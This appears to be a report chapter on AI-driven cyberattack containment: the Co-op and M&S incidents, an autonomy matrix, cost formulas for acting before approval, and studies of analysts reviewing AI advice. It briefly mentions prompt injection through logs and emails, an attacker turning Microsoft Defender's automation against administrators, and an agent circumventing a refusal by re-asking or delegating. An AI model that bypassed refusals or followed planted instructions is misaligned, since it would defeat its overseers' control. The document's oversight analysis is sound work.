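The Co-op Group, a member-owned British retailer that also runs funeral, legal and insurance businesses, was attacked days after M&S. Rob Elsey, who runs its technology, and Dominic Kendal-Ward, its general counsel, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee how the company had responded.

The attackers impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to get the employee's account reset. About an hour later they began to misuse it. The table shows which steps were taken by machines and which by people.

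| Date in 2025 | Step | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 25 April | Restrict the account and alert the security team | Machines |
| Over the next 12 to 24 hours | Lock accounts and limit what the attackers could do | People |
| Sunday 27 April | Cut remote access and call in investigators already on contract | People |
| Thursday 1 May | Block traffic to internet addresses known to be hostile | Machines |
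| Thursday 1 May or Friday 2 May | Pause all communication within the affected network zone | People |
| About the next week | Keep the block in place and rebuild about 40 key systems | People |

The security team logged in within an hour of the first malicious activity, and the early steps disrupted little apart from some remote working. Computer Weekly quoted a Co-op spokesperson describing "a small impact" on back-office and call centre services.

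But these steps had not removed the attackers. On the Thursday, software inside the network began trying to contact a website they controlled. Elsey described this as the stage at which ransomware would arrive. The Co-op's defences recognised and blocked the addresses. But staff were watching some 4,000 contacts a minute, and Elsey told MPs that nobody could guarantee that every hostile address was on the list. The team therefore paused all communication within the zone. It then found that the intrusion had spread to several of the main controllers, and it kept communication paused during the rebuilding. Service returned after about 14 days. Elsey said the malicious traffic appeared on the Thursday, while Kendal-Ward said the systems were closed on the Friday.

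Under the rule, *p* was close to 100% by then, and the question was whether the automatic block prevented enough of the loss by itself. The two automatic actions were narrow and easy to reverse, and people decided to stop part of the business. Elsey did not mention AI, and neither automatic action would have required it, since a fixed rule can restrict an account that attempts something forbidden or block an address on a list.

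The Co-op had divided its network into separate zones, so even the widest action left much of the business running. All its shops stayed open, and its online sales, payments, wholesale and insurance businesses carried on. But its depots went back to manual processes, and the BBC's *'They yanked their own plug'* describes bare shelves. Funeral staff worked on paper. The legal business, whose staff all logged in through systems the security team had locked down, stopped taking new clients.

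The shutdown also hurt people who had no say in it. The Co-op supplies other, independent co-operative societies, and the trouble in its depots affected them too. In October 2026, about seventeen months later, *Scotmid recovers to £1.2m trading profit in half-year report* (Hadfield, 2026) described one of these societies as still recovering from the supply disruption. The Co-op also had to decide which of its own shops to supply first. It considered what it calls lifeline stores, in places such as the Scottish Highlands and islands, where customers may have no other shop nearby. A comparison of lost profits would have given these shops no special weight.

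Elsey said that the Co-op's leaders had rehearsed "this precise scenario" before the attack and that the board knew who would take which role. Kendal-Ward thought the most useful preparation had been for making decisions under pressure, because nobody can predict which system an attack will hit. The Co-op also had paper processes ready, but he suggested their value depends on how often a company tests them. Elsey called reliance on pen and paper unsustainable and wanted separate backup systems for the most important work.

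### What the shutdown cost

In its trading update for 2025, Co-op (2026) estimates that restricting its systems reduced revenue by £285 million and profit by £107 million. The lost profit consists of £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. Co-op had not insured specifically against such an attack and did not expect to recover much. The full table in its announcement shows that its underlying operating result fell from a profit of £131 million in 2024 to a loss of £35 million, though a rise of about £150 million in other costs also contributed.

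The £107 million is a rare published, though approximate, estimate of *D*. It may be too high, because the Co-op would have had to rebuild the compromised controllers even if it had not paused the zone. It may also be too low, because it covers only direct effects, and the company says some shoppers changed their habits for the rest of the year. The figures were unaudited when the Co-op published them.

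If *p* was close to 100%, the shutdown had to prevent more than about £107 million of further loss to pay for itself. Nobody can measure that loss, because the ransomware never ran. The theft of members' names, contact details and dates of birth does not belong in the calculation, because the shutdown did not prevent it.

People claiming to be the attackers confirmed part of the Co-op's account when they complained to the BBC that the company had taken its systems offline before they could infect it with ransomware. Jen Ellis of the Ransomware Task Force told the BBC that accepting short-term disruption to avoid a longer one seemed "a good call". But the attackers also claimed to have been in the network long before anyone noticed them, whereas the Co-op says it detected them within hours, and each side has reason to give the version that makes it look better.

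### Marks & Spencer and the limits of comparison

The attack on M&S began in a similar way, with someone impersonating an employee, but it lasted much longer. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's other session that day, Norman said the break-in happened on 17 April and was discovered on the afternoon of Saturday 19 April. M&S held its first crisis meeting at ten that night. It then took many of its systems offline, which its witnesses described as a deliberate human decision. More than half its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack.

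M&S stopped taking online orders for 46 days, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis*, a reconstruction from public sources. Its Click & Collect service did not return until August, and it reset and restored more than 600 applications. Norman estimated that each week without online sales cost roughly £10 million in profit. S&P Global (2025) calculated that the expected £300 million loss was about a third of the previous year's operating profit.

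M&S's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) list £131.3 million of costs directly related to the incident and £100 million of insurance income. Online sales of fashion, home and beauty products fell by 58.5% in the first quarter and by 18.4% over the year. Adjusted profit before tax fell from £881.1 million to £671.4 million, even with the insurance money.

Both M&S and the Co-op took systems offline, so that step alone doesn't explain why the Co-op came off better, though Norman thought the Co-op had probably done so more radically. It is also unclear how long M&S waited. Databarracks dates the shutdown of M&S's core systems to 25 April, six days after the discovery, but according to Computer Weekly's timeline, M&S had said by 24 April that it had already moved some processes offline.

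Other differences could also explain the outcomes. The Co-op noticed the misuse of the account within minutes, while M&S took two days to discover its intruders. M&S also had old, closely connected systems, which made it easier for an intruder to move between them and harder to restore them safely. M&S made about a third of its clothing and home sales through its website, whereas the Co-op's online business was in a part of the network that the attack did not reach.

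The Co-op did not clearly do better financially either. Its £86 million of lost margin was about two-thirds of its previous year's underlying operating profit, compared with a third for M&S on the early estimate. This comparison is rough because the two companies measured their losses differently.

Two well-known cases are also a poor sample. Claims Journal's *UK Companies Should Have to Disclose Major Cyberattacks, M&S Says* (2025) reports Norman's belief that two other large British companies had suffered major attacks in the previous four months without disclosing them. Companies have even less reason to publicise a shutdown prompted by a false positive. Without those cases, nobody can say how often a company's decision to shut down its own systems proves unnecessary.

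## Deciding in advance what AI may do alone

At 2.50 on a Saturday morning, with the intruder already on the delivery server, the CISO had to decide whether to isolate it. She and the operations director could have made that decision earlier, on a weekday afternoon, and pre-authorised AI to carry it out.

Companies can pre-authorise people as well as software. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about intruders who use AI agents, urges organisations to designate people for "preapproved and tested containment actions". AI needs tighter instructions than these people. Bromiley observes that in automated attack testing, someone has to program in the hesitation that a human tester has before doing damage.

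### What has to be agreed

Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026), an article sponsored by the automation company Tines, gives the example of an AI agent that sees suspicious activity and recommends disabling an account used by a company's payment system. The agent may be right about the threat, but its risk score does not show whether disabling the account would pause a background task or stop customers from paying. Only the people who run the payment service know that, so they and the security team have to agree when AI may act immediately and what happens when the approver doesn't answer. The article advises against letting silence count as approval by default.

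In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel proposes that senior managers name the processes that must not be interrupted and those that can tolerate immediate action by AI. For the latter, they would accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of the AI's actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand. Security specialists would then turn these decisions into settings.

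Making managers state an error rate is useful, but the rate means little without the cost of each error. With the figures used so far for the distributor, needlessly shutting down the ordering system once costs as much as needlessly isolating 2,500 laptops.

A company can turn such an agreement into a working grant of authority in five steps:

1. List the actions AI could take, starting with those it already takes.
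2. Set an autonomy level for each kind of action.
3. Name the person who answers for it.
4. Set the tools' permissions so that AI cannot exceed the limits.
5. Choose a date on which the grant expires.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

In August 2026, the SANS Institute published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a form for recording these decisions. It is a table with one row for each security workflow (a recurring job such as removing phishing emails) in which a mistake by AI could be damaging or hard to reverse. The matrix sorts AI's actions into five classes, and each class in a workflow gets its own autonomy level.

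| Class | Example at the distributor | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the login records | Change nothing, but expose sensitive data |
| Write | Isolate a laptop or lock an account | Disrupt work until someone notices and reverses it |
| Send | Email the clerk or a supplier | Spread a message that nobody can recall |
| Spend | Buy extra cloud capacity | Use up a budget before anyone looks |
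| Delete | Purge an email or stop a running program | Destroy something for good |

An action is a Write if AI can completely undo it by itself, in the same system and without a saved copy, and a Delete if it cannot. Isolating a laptop is a Write because AI can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program is a Delete, although it sounds milder than isolating a laptop, because AI cannot restore what was in memory. Purging an email is a Delete even if the company keeps backups. Otherwise a team could reclassify a dangerous action as a Write by adding a backup, and the action would still be labelled a Write if the backup failed.

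In the matrix, the autonomy level depends on the action's class, the blast radius of a mistake and how quickly someone can reverse it. Isolating the delivery server is a Write, like isolating a laptop, but doing it by mistake does far more harm. AI may therefore act alone only when someone can undo the action before the damage spreads. If the first lorry leaves at six, mistakenly isolating the server at midnight does little harm as long as somebody notices by five, but the same mistake at half past five delays the deliveries.

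A company can sometimes give AI more freedom by making its actions reversible. For example, an agent that moves phishing emails into a quarantine where staff can recover them needs less supervision than one that deletes them permanently.

Each row records five decisions. The table shows how the distributor might fill in the row for isolating computers.

| Decision | What it settles | The distributor's entry |
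|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How independently AI may take each class of action | **Read:** Independent. **Write:** Conditional for laptops, up to five per incident and only on high-confidence alerts; Supervised for servers. **Send:** Advisory, so AI drafts a message to the laptop's user and an analyst sends it. **Delete:** Supervised, so an analyst approves before AI stops a program. **Spend:** does not occur. |
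| Accountable person | Who answers for AI's actions and may renew or change the grant | The CISO, by name and title |
| Gate | Which actions a person approves, overrides or reverses | The CISO approves the isolation of any server and of any laptop after the fifth. The night analyst may reconnect any laptop. |
| Residual risk | What harm could still happen, and what limits it | AI may cut off someone doing urgent work, such as the monthly payroll. Each isolation alerts the night analyst, who can reconnect the laptop within ten minutes. |
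| Re-evaluation trigger | Which events reopen the grant, and when it expires | Two mistaken isolations in a quarter, any isolation outside the limits, or a new version of the AI model. The row expires on 30 June 2027. |

An agent begins at Supervised, and the CISO may move it to Conditional after, say, three months of accurate recommendations. When the row expires, any higher level reverts to Supervised until the CISO renews the row.

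The entry for Send could cause an unexpected delay. If a playbook isolates the laptop and emails the clerk in one step, the matrix applies the lower of the two levels to the whole step, so the isolation would have to wait for the email. The distributor should put the two actions in separate steps.

The row has no effect until someone changes the agent's permissions. The distributor could give the agent an account that can isolate laptops but has to request approval for servers. If the same agent also cleans up phishing emails, it needs a separate account for that job, or it would hold the combined permissions of both rows. It also must not bypass a limit by passing the task to another agent with wider permissions. Some products cannot require approval for one kind of action while allowing another without it. In that case, the company needs a manual check or a lower autonomy level.

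Numerical limits also protect against manipulation. Slankamenac warns in Gibson that attackers may hide instructions in the emails, logs and web pages a security agent reads. Under the matrix, workflows that involve such material generally need either approval for high-impact actions or narrower limits. An attacker who takes control of the distributor's agent through a log file could still isolate five laptops, but not the whole sales department.

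### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Comparing *pB* with *D* shows whether containment is worthwhile. A company writing a policy also has to decide whether AI should contain the system immediately or wait for approval. Waiting gives the intruder more time but lets a reviewer stop a needless disruption.

As before, *p* is the probability that the attack is real and *D* is the cost of the disruption. Three more quantities matter here:

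- *λ* (lambda), the loss per hour while the intruder is free
- *τ* (tau), the number of hours until someone approves or refuses
- *q*, the share of false positives that the reviewer catches

| | Attack is real (probability *p*) | False positive (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act first | *D* | *D* |
| Ask first | *D* + *λτ* | (1 − *q*)*D* |

If the attack is real, both policies lead to containment and cost *D*, but asking first adds *τ* hours of losses at *λ* an hour. If it is a false positive, acting first costs *D*, while asking first costs *D* only when the reviewer fails to catch the mistake. On average, then, asking adds *pλτ* and saves (1 − *p*)*qD*. AI should act first when

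*pλτ* > (1 − *p*)*qD*.

Suppose an alert has a 60% chance of being real, approval takes half an hour and the reviewer catches 80% of false positives. An intruder does £5,000 of damage an hour on the clerk's laptop and £50,000 an hour on the ordering system.

| | Clerk's laptop | Ordering system |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption, *D* | £200 | £500,000 |
| Hourly loss, *λ* | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| Average cost of waiting, *pλτ* | 0.6 × £5,000 × 0.5 = £1,500 | 0.6 × £50,000 × 0.5 = £15,000 |
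| Average saving from review, (1 − *p*)*qD* | 0.4 × 0.8 × £200 = £64 | 0.4 × 0.8 × £500,000 = £160,000 |
| Cheaper policy | Act first | Ask first |

The intruder does ten times as much damage per hour on the ordering system as on the laptop, but AI should still wait for approval before shutting the ordering system down, because a needless shutdown costs 2,500 times as much as needlessly isolating the laptop. Acting first becomes cheaper for the ordering system only if approval takes more than about 5.3 hours, which is £160,000 divided by the £30,000 average cost of each hour's delay.

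That limit applies to the wait the company expects when the alert arrives. If the CISO has already failed to answer for five hours, the losses from those hours can't be undone, and the decision should depend on how much longer an answer will take. A policy that shuts the system down after a fixed period of silence can therefore be wrong if the CISO is about to land and switch on her phone. Naming a deputy would usually be better.

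With the other figures unchanged, acting first on the ordering system becomes cheaper than waiting when *p*, the chance that the alert is real, is above about 94%. For the laptop, the threshold is about 6%. This qualifies the advice to isolate a laptop even when only one alert in a hundred is real, because that advice compared isolation with leaving the laptop connected, not with waiting for a reviewer. If a reviewer can answer within half an hour, waiting saves about £130 on average at that probability. The rule leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time, which could easily cancel the saving.

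Even a reviewer who caught only 8% of false positives would be worth waiting half an hour for, because each needless shutdown of the ordering system is so expensive. But the rule assumes that the reviewer never refuses to contain a real attack. If reviewers sometimes do, asking first is more expensive than it appears.

The rule also assumes that losses from an intruder grow at a steady rate, but ransomware may do almost nothing for hours and then encrypt everything in minutes. If that happens during the half-hour wait, an hourly average badly understates the losses from waiting. The rule further assumes that containment stops the losses completely, which it does not if the intruder has access to other machines.

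The assumption that a false positive costs the full *D* is the easiest to change. If AI acts first and a reviewer reverses the mistake half an hour later, the company may lose much less. *D* is then the cost of the disruption up to the reversal, plus the cost of restarting. For the ordering system, acting first would be cheaper if that total were below about £47,000, since 0.4 × 0.8 × £47,000 is roughly the £15,000 average cost of waiting. A distributor that wanted faster containment might therefore gain more from practising a quick restart than from buying a more accurate detector. The matrix's preference for reversible actions also rests on the lower cost of mistakes that can be undone.

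### Microsoft's automatic containment

Some widely used security products already act without waiting for a person's approval. Microsoft Defender, a set of products covering computers, accounts, email and online services, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says the feature combines signals from all of these into a single incident, identifies the computers and accounts that the attacker controls, and contains them. It relies on evidence about the whole attack, so a strange script on the clerk's laptop might not trigger it unless someone then used the clerk's password to log in to the delivery server. Its models include decision trees, neural networks and small language models, each built for a particular purpose.

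The available actions differ in how much they cut off. Defender can block traffic to and from a suspicious device, or suspend an account in the company's login system. It can also leave the account active but stop protected computers from accepting it, which interrupts less of the user's work. A newer action isolates a compromised computer for a set time, leaving it connected to little besides the security services that staff need to investigate it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported in May that Microsoft had given no date for the isolation feature's full release.

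Administrators can exempt accounts, internet addresses and groups of devices from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five settings for a group of devices, ranging from full automation to none. The three settings in between require approval for some or all remedial actions. The distributor could put the delivery server in a group that requires approval and leave the laptops on full automation. But these exclusions don't include a cap on the number of machines, so the distributor would have to enforce its limit of five laptops some other way.

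Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection, and an intruder who takes over an exempt account would meet less resistance. A customer who wants to opt out of the whole feature must open a support case and explain why. Microsoft told CSO Online that it recommends keeping the feature on by default. A company that has never looked at these settings may therefore have given AI authority to disable its accounts without anyone there deciding to. It should probably record this in the first row of its matrix.

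Staff can reverse every automatic action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how they select the contained computer or account on the incident page and release it.

The published results come mainly from Microsoft, which puts its confidence level for containment at 99% or higher, based on data from customers' systems. This figure is the precision, the share of detections that are real attacks, and Microsoft decides which are real using machine-learning results and its own experts' judgement. It also runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. At 99% precision, AI should act before human review even on the distributor's ordering system, because waiting half an hour costs £24,750 on average and review saves an average of £4,000. But an average across Microsoft's customers may not apply to a company with unusual software,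 and precision does not measure how many attacks Microsoft Defender misses.

The speed figures also come from the vendor. Cyber Security News repeats Microsoft's claim that it stops ransomware in three minutes on average, and describes a case from early 2024 in which Defender acted within two minutes and kept more than 2,000 devices from being encrypted. Such cases show that fast containment can work, but neither figure measures how much disruption mistaken actions caused, which a company also needs to know when choosing a policy.

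Even a correct action can cause trouble if analysts don't know its source. CSO Online describes research by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, who observed an incident in spring 2025. An employee had entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The company's analysts did not realise Defender was responsible and mistook the restrictions for a spreading attack. They called in the security leadership before further investigation revealed the cause. Defender had identified a genuine threat, and the analysts could have reversed its actions at any time, but they first had to know that Defender had taken them. The distributor's row addresses this problem by alerting the night analyst to each isolation.

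Enriquez then tested whether an attacker could use the feature against its owner. He built a small network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local administrator's, so nobody could manage the network. A laboratory test on one small network does not show how often this could happen in a real company. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, concluded that companies should tune these features carefully, because attackers can use an unconfigured one to lock out administrators and delay the response.

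The test also shows a weakness in the approval-delay rule. Defender correctly detected an attack, so *p* was close to 100% and the rule would have favoured acting first. The damage came from how many accounts it disabled and whose they were. A company can reduce this risk by capping the number of accounts AI may disable and exempting one closely guarded emergency account, though exemptions carry their own risk.

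Other vendors sell similar products. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that Blackpoint's agent contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself.

### How many organisations have a written policy

In Bromiley's survey, 41% of practitioners said their organisation uses generative AI for security tasks under strict policy. Another 39% described the use as informal, with no policy, and 13% wanted to use it but did not yet. *The AI Security Gap*, by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, reports that 38% of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. That is close to Bromiley's 41%, but ISACA's figure covers AI in general. A company could also have a strict policy on what its analysts may paste into a chatbot but no policy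 on whether AI may lock accounts.

Managers may overestimate how much their organisations have decided about managing AI risk. Half of the security leaders who answered a separate set of Bromiley's questions reported a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. The figures come from 57 leaders and 536 practitioners (SANS Institute, 2026). Because there were so few leaders, their figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and the true gap could be small or very large. The sponsors included Microsoft, Google and other companies that sell AI security products.

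Companies use AI less often for containment than for detection. In the Tines survey that Cybersecurity Dive describes, 64% of respondents used AI to detect threats and 26% used it for containment, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. But 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The survey had only 70 respondents, and Tines benefits if companies automate more, so the exact figures deserve little weight. If the plans are roughly typical, many companies will give AI more authority before they have a policy that covers it.

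### Whether the decision has only moved

A sceptic could object that pre-authorisation merely moves an unexamined decision to an earlier date. An analyst who clicks "approve" without reading the alert makes a careless decision about one laptop, but a CISO who signs a broad grant without reading it does so for every laptop for six months, before anyone knows the circumstances. If nobody revisits the grant, the company may still be relying on it after the staff, software and AI model have all changed.

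The objection holds for broad grants, such as "AI may contain high-confidence threats". It is weaker against the distributor's row, which covers one action, sets a maximum and leaves servers to a person. The CISO can also examine such a grant far more thoroughly than an analyst can examine an alert at 2.10. She can consult the operations director, try the isolation on a few laptops and time how long it takes to reconnect them.

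The main reply is that the grant expires and that certain events reopen it sooner. After two mistaken isolations in a quarter, or on 30 June at the latest, the CISO has to review what AI did and decide again. If the grant expires without a new decision, AI falls back to Supervised. This gives her a strong reason to act, but it weakens security if she forgets, because the next intruder gets an extra half-hour on a laptop while AI waits for an analyst. The distributor should set the reminder for several weeks before the grant expires.

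Expiry works only if the accountable person reconsiders the grant before renewing it, and a busy CISO can renew one without much thought. To guard against this, the matrix requires her to base each renewal on AI's record in that workflow, and requires the company to count the renewals that cite no evidence. Many companies would struggle to supply that evidence. Only 17% of Bromiley's respondents formally track the false-positive rate of their AI tools, and 25% track the share of real threats the tools catch.

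Even a company with good records may have too few cases to judge how reliable AI is. If AI isolated 20 laptops in a quarter without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This hardly matters for laptops, because acting first is cheaper even at much higher error rates. But AI should act first on the ordering system only if more than about 94% of its alerts are real, and showing that would take roughly 50 correct decisions in a row. The company will probably never face 50 suspected attacks on that system. It can therefore use AI's record to decide which small, frequent actions AI may take alone, but for large, rare actions it has to rely on exercises and on the judgement of the people who sign the authorisation.

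A trigger based on a number of mistakes has a related flaw, because it ignores how many isolations the tool made. Two mistaken isolations out of ten would be alarming. But at a larger company with 400 isolations a quarter, a tool that exactly met Microsoft's 99% figure would make about four mistakes each quarter, enough to trip the same trigger. The company should set the trigger as both a rate and a number.

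Changes to the AI model are even harder to handle. The matrix treats a significant change as grounds for reopening a grant, because the authority was granted based on how the old version performed. But Microsoft describes continuous engineering and validation of its models rather than a single fixed release, so a customer may be unable to say when one version replaced another. A model change may then never prompt a review, which leaves the grant's expiry date as the only dependable time to check whether the AI still behaves as it did when the CISO signed.

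## Making human approval and override work

The distributor's grant lets the AI isolate laptops without approval, but requires approval before it isolates a server or stops a program. Waiting for approval is worthwhile only if the approver can tell a sound request from a mistaken one. The approver needs enough time, evidence other than the AI's own summary, and authority to refuse. The company also needs someone on duty to respond, and a tested way to stop the AI and undo its actions. Without these, approval does little more than add a signature to a log, and the analyst who signed becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

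### How often analysts catch wrong advice

The most useful experiment is Microsoft's test of its own AI agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as phishing, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 real emails and earned more for speed and accuracy. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups. In the first, 52 analysts worked unaided. In the second, 56 saw the suspicious emails first, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. In the third, 59 received the emails in the agent's order but didn't know that an agent had sorted them.

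The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono invented some. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged safe and one harmless email that it had supposedly judged malicious, both with plausible explanations. Bono told the advised analysts that 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "safe" verdicts were correct.

| Agent's verdict | What the table counts | Unaided analysts | Advised analysts |
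|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correctly | Analysts who agreed | 82% | 88% |
| "Safe", correctly | Analysts who agreed | 65% | 86% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Analysts who made the same mistake | 48% | 54% |
| "Safe", wrongly | Analysts who made the same mistake | 17% | 46% |

A wrong "safe" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. Deferring to the agent helped when its "safe" verdict was right, reducing the share of safe emails that analysts wrongly flagged from 35% to 14%. The differences for "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp those.

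But the advised analysts still accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, and a request to isolate a machine usually rests on a verdict of that kind. A reviewer who did equally well at the distributor would catch 46% of false positives, compared with the 80% assumed earlier. Review would then save an average of £92,000 on the ordering system instead of £160,000. That is still far more than the £15,000 cost of waiting half an hour, but acting first would become cheaper once the expected wait passed about three hours, down from five. The comparison is rough because Bono's analysts were judging emails, not servers, and they appear to have spent only about two minutes on each email.

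Microsoft's product closes emails without showing them to anyone if the agent judges them safe. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. But in the trial, advised analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly missed. If the agent recognises 80% of malicious emails, analysts who read only what it flags will catch about 70% of attacks, and analysts who read everything will catch about 81%. Catching the extra attacks may not justify reading hundreds of harmless emails, but an accountable person should make that choice knowingly.

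Many earlier experiments probably exaggerate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that suited their work. Training may also help. In a military identification experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from West Point, the US Army's academy, had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than members of the public. But wrong advice still misled many of Bono's participants, who were professionals doing familiar work for performance pay.

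The 25 SOC staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said they worried less about false positives and more about attacks they might miss by relying on a language model.

### Enough time

To judge a request to isolate the delivery server, the CISO has to check the login records, find out what depends on the server and perhaps call the operations director. That takes at least several minutes. An analyst who receives 60 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most eight minutes for each.

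In an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from AI. In 560 assisted assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the experts' errors larger. If security work is similar, a SOC that only counts mistaken approvals will underestimate the harm from rushing.

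When reviewers lack time, the log shows decisions made within seconds or a burst of approvals at the end of a shift. Four seconds may be enough to approve disconnecting a laptop that AI can reconnect at once, but approving the same action for a server that quickly means that nobody read the evidence.

### Evidence the AI did not write

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises decades of research on automation, which distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. Explanations can make people rely on AI even more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance, which supports the similar rule in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

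A request to isolate the delivery server should therefore begin with the login records and a list of the deliveries that could be affected. The CISO would record a provisional view before seeing the AI's recommendation. This process is too slow to use for every laptop but reasonable for a server.

A summary is a poor substitute for the records because readers cannot notice what it leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which summaries written entirely by AI often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with AI took the analysts less effort and were easier to read.

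A second AI can check the first if it works separately. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using language models to judge alerts and found that a model reviewing its own conclusion in the same context can add errors. The researchers then built a system in which one model states its conclusion and a separate judge examines it, and which requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%. The new system changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the separation. The researchers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions.

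Attackers may also try to mislead a defensive AI, so reviewers need some evidence the AI did not select. A company can log which records reviewers open to check whether they use this evidence. If reviewers give approval without opening any records, or copy their reasons from the AI's summary, that suggests they are not using it.

### Authority to refuse

An analyst has little real authority to refuse if the contractor pays per alert cleared, or if managers criticise every refusal that turns out to be wrong. The design of the screen also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with help from AI were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written justification and a phone call, more bad requests will get through. The distributor should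 ask for a reason in both cases or in neither.

The agent also has to abide by a refusal. If the CISO refuses to isolate the delivery server, the agent should not ask the deputy for approval ten minutes later, or achieve the same result by blocking the server's connections one by one.

The clearest sign of trouble with the approval process is a log with no refusals over several months. Other signs are refusals that managers routinely overturn and requests that reappear until somebody approves them.

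### Someone on duty

If the CISO is the named approver, the company needs a rota and a deputy with the same authority for times when she can't be reached, such as at night. The CISO and the deputy both need access to the evidence from home. Britain's data protection regulator included an understaffed SOC among its criticisms when it penalised the outsourcing company Capita over a 2023 breach.

Expired requests show that nobody was there to answer, but average response times can hide the problem. If staff answer 90 daytime requests in three minutes each and ten night-time requests in two hours each, the average is under 15 minutes. The distributor should report response times for nights and weekends separately, since attackers prefer those hours.

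### Reading the approval rate

Good public figures on how often SOC analysts approve agents' requests are hard to find, and the agreement rates in Bono's trial are probably the nearest substitute. Even a company that knows its own approval rate may struggle to interpret it, because a rate near 100% can mean either that nobody is checking or that the AI is nearly always right. If 1 in 100 requests is mistaken, a perfect reviewer approves 99 of the 100, while a reviewer who never looks approves them all.

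A better test, suggested by Bono's invented mistakes, is for the SOC to mix in a few requests it knows are wrong and set the gate to discard any that analysts approve. If analysts refuse 16 out of 20, they are catching about 80% of false positives, though with so few tests the true figure could be from 56% to 94%. Staff should know that the SOC runs such tests, but not which requests are part of them.

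### Time saved, and a simulated SOC

AI assistance saves time. In Bono's trial, analysts advised by an AI agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as unaided ones, or 3.1 times as many when Bono assumed a less accurate agent and more malicious emails. These figures assume that analysts skip the emails the agent judges safe. Skipping them accounts for 83% of the gain, so most of the saving comes from removing human review rather than making it faster.

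*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists an earlier Microsoft trial in which 149 novices using the company's Security Copilot assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft was again testing its own product, and experienced analysts might gain less.

There is less evidence from everyday work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* followed 45 analysts at one organisation for ten months and collected 3,090 of their queries to a language model. The analysts used the model mainly to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence of how people behave when an agent asks permission to act.

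Mohsin and colleagues tested a more independent assistant, CyberAlly, in a simulated SOC. They adapted a language model for security work and connected it to the SOC's tools. The exercises simulated a port with 55 virtual machines and typically set four attackers against ten defenders. The attackers targeted depth sensors, an iron ore conveyor belt and driverless trains.

With CyberAlly, the share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigations took one hour instead of three, and response times dropped from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts checked everything at first but intervened less as their trust grew. By the last scenario, CyberAlly handled most routine work by itself.

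A case study like this shows only that such an arrangement can work in an exercise. Mohsin and colleagues built the assistant they were testing and trained it partly on data from earlier exercises in the same series. They compared performance before and after, without randomly assigning some teams to work unaided, so practice or easier attacks could explain part of the gain. They also count the analysts' growing trust as a success, but Bono's results give reason for caution, because analysts who trust an assistant may stop noticing its mistakes.

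### When automatic action hits healthy systems

Some automated actions do harm before anyone has a chance to refuse them. In April 2010 a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to treat an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and quarantine it. Healthy computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. McAfee withdrew the update the same day but could not send a correction to machines that were cut off, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

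In January 2023 a faulty Microsoft Defender rule deleted program shortcuts from users' Start menus and taskbars. Microsoft corrected the rule within about a day, but the correction did not bring the shortcuts back, and Microsoft's recovery script restored only some of them.

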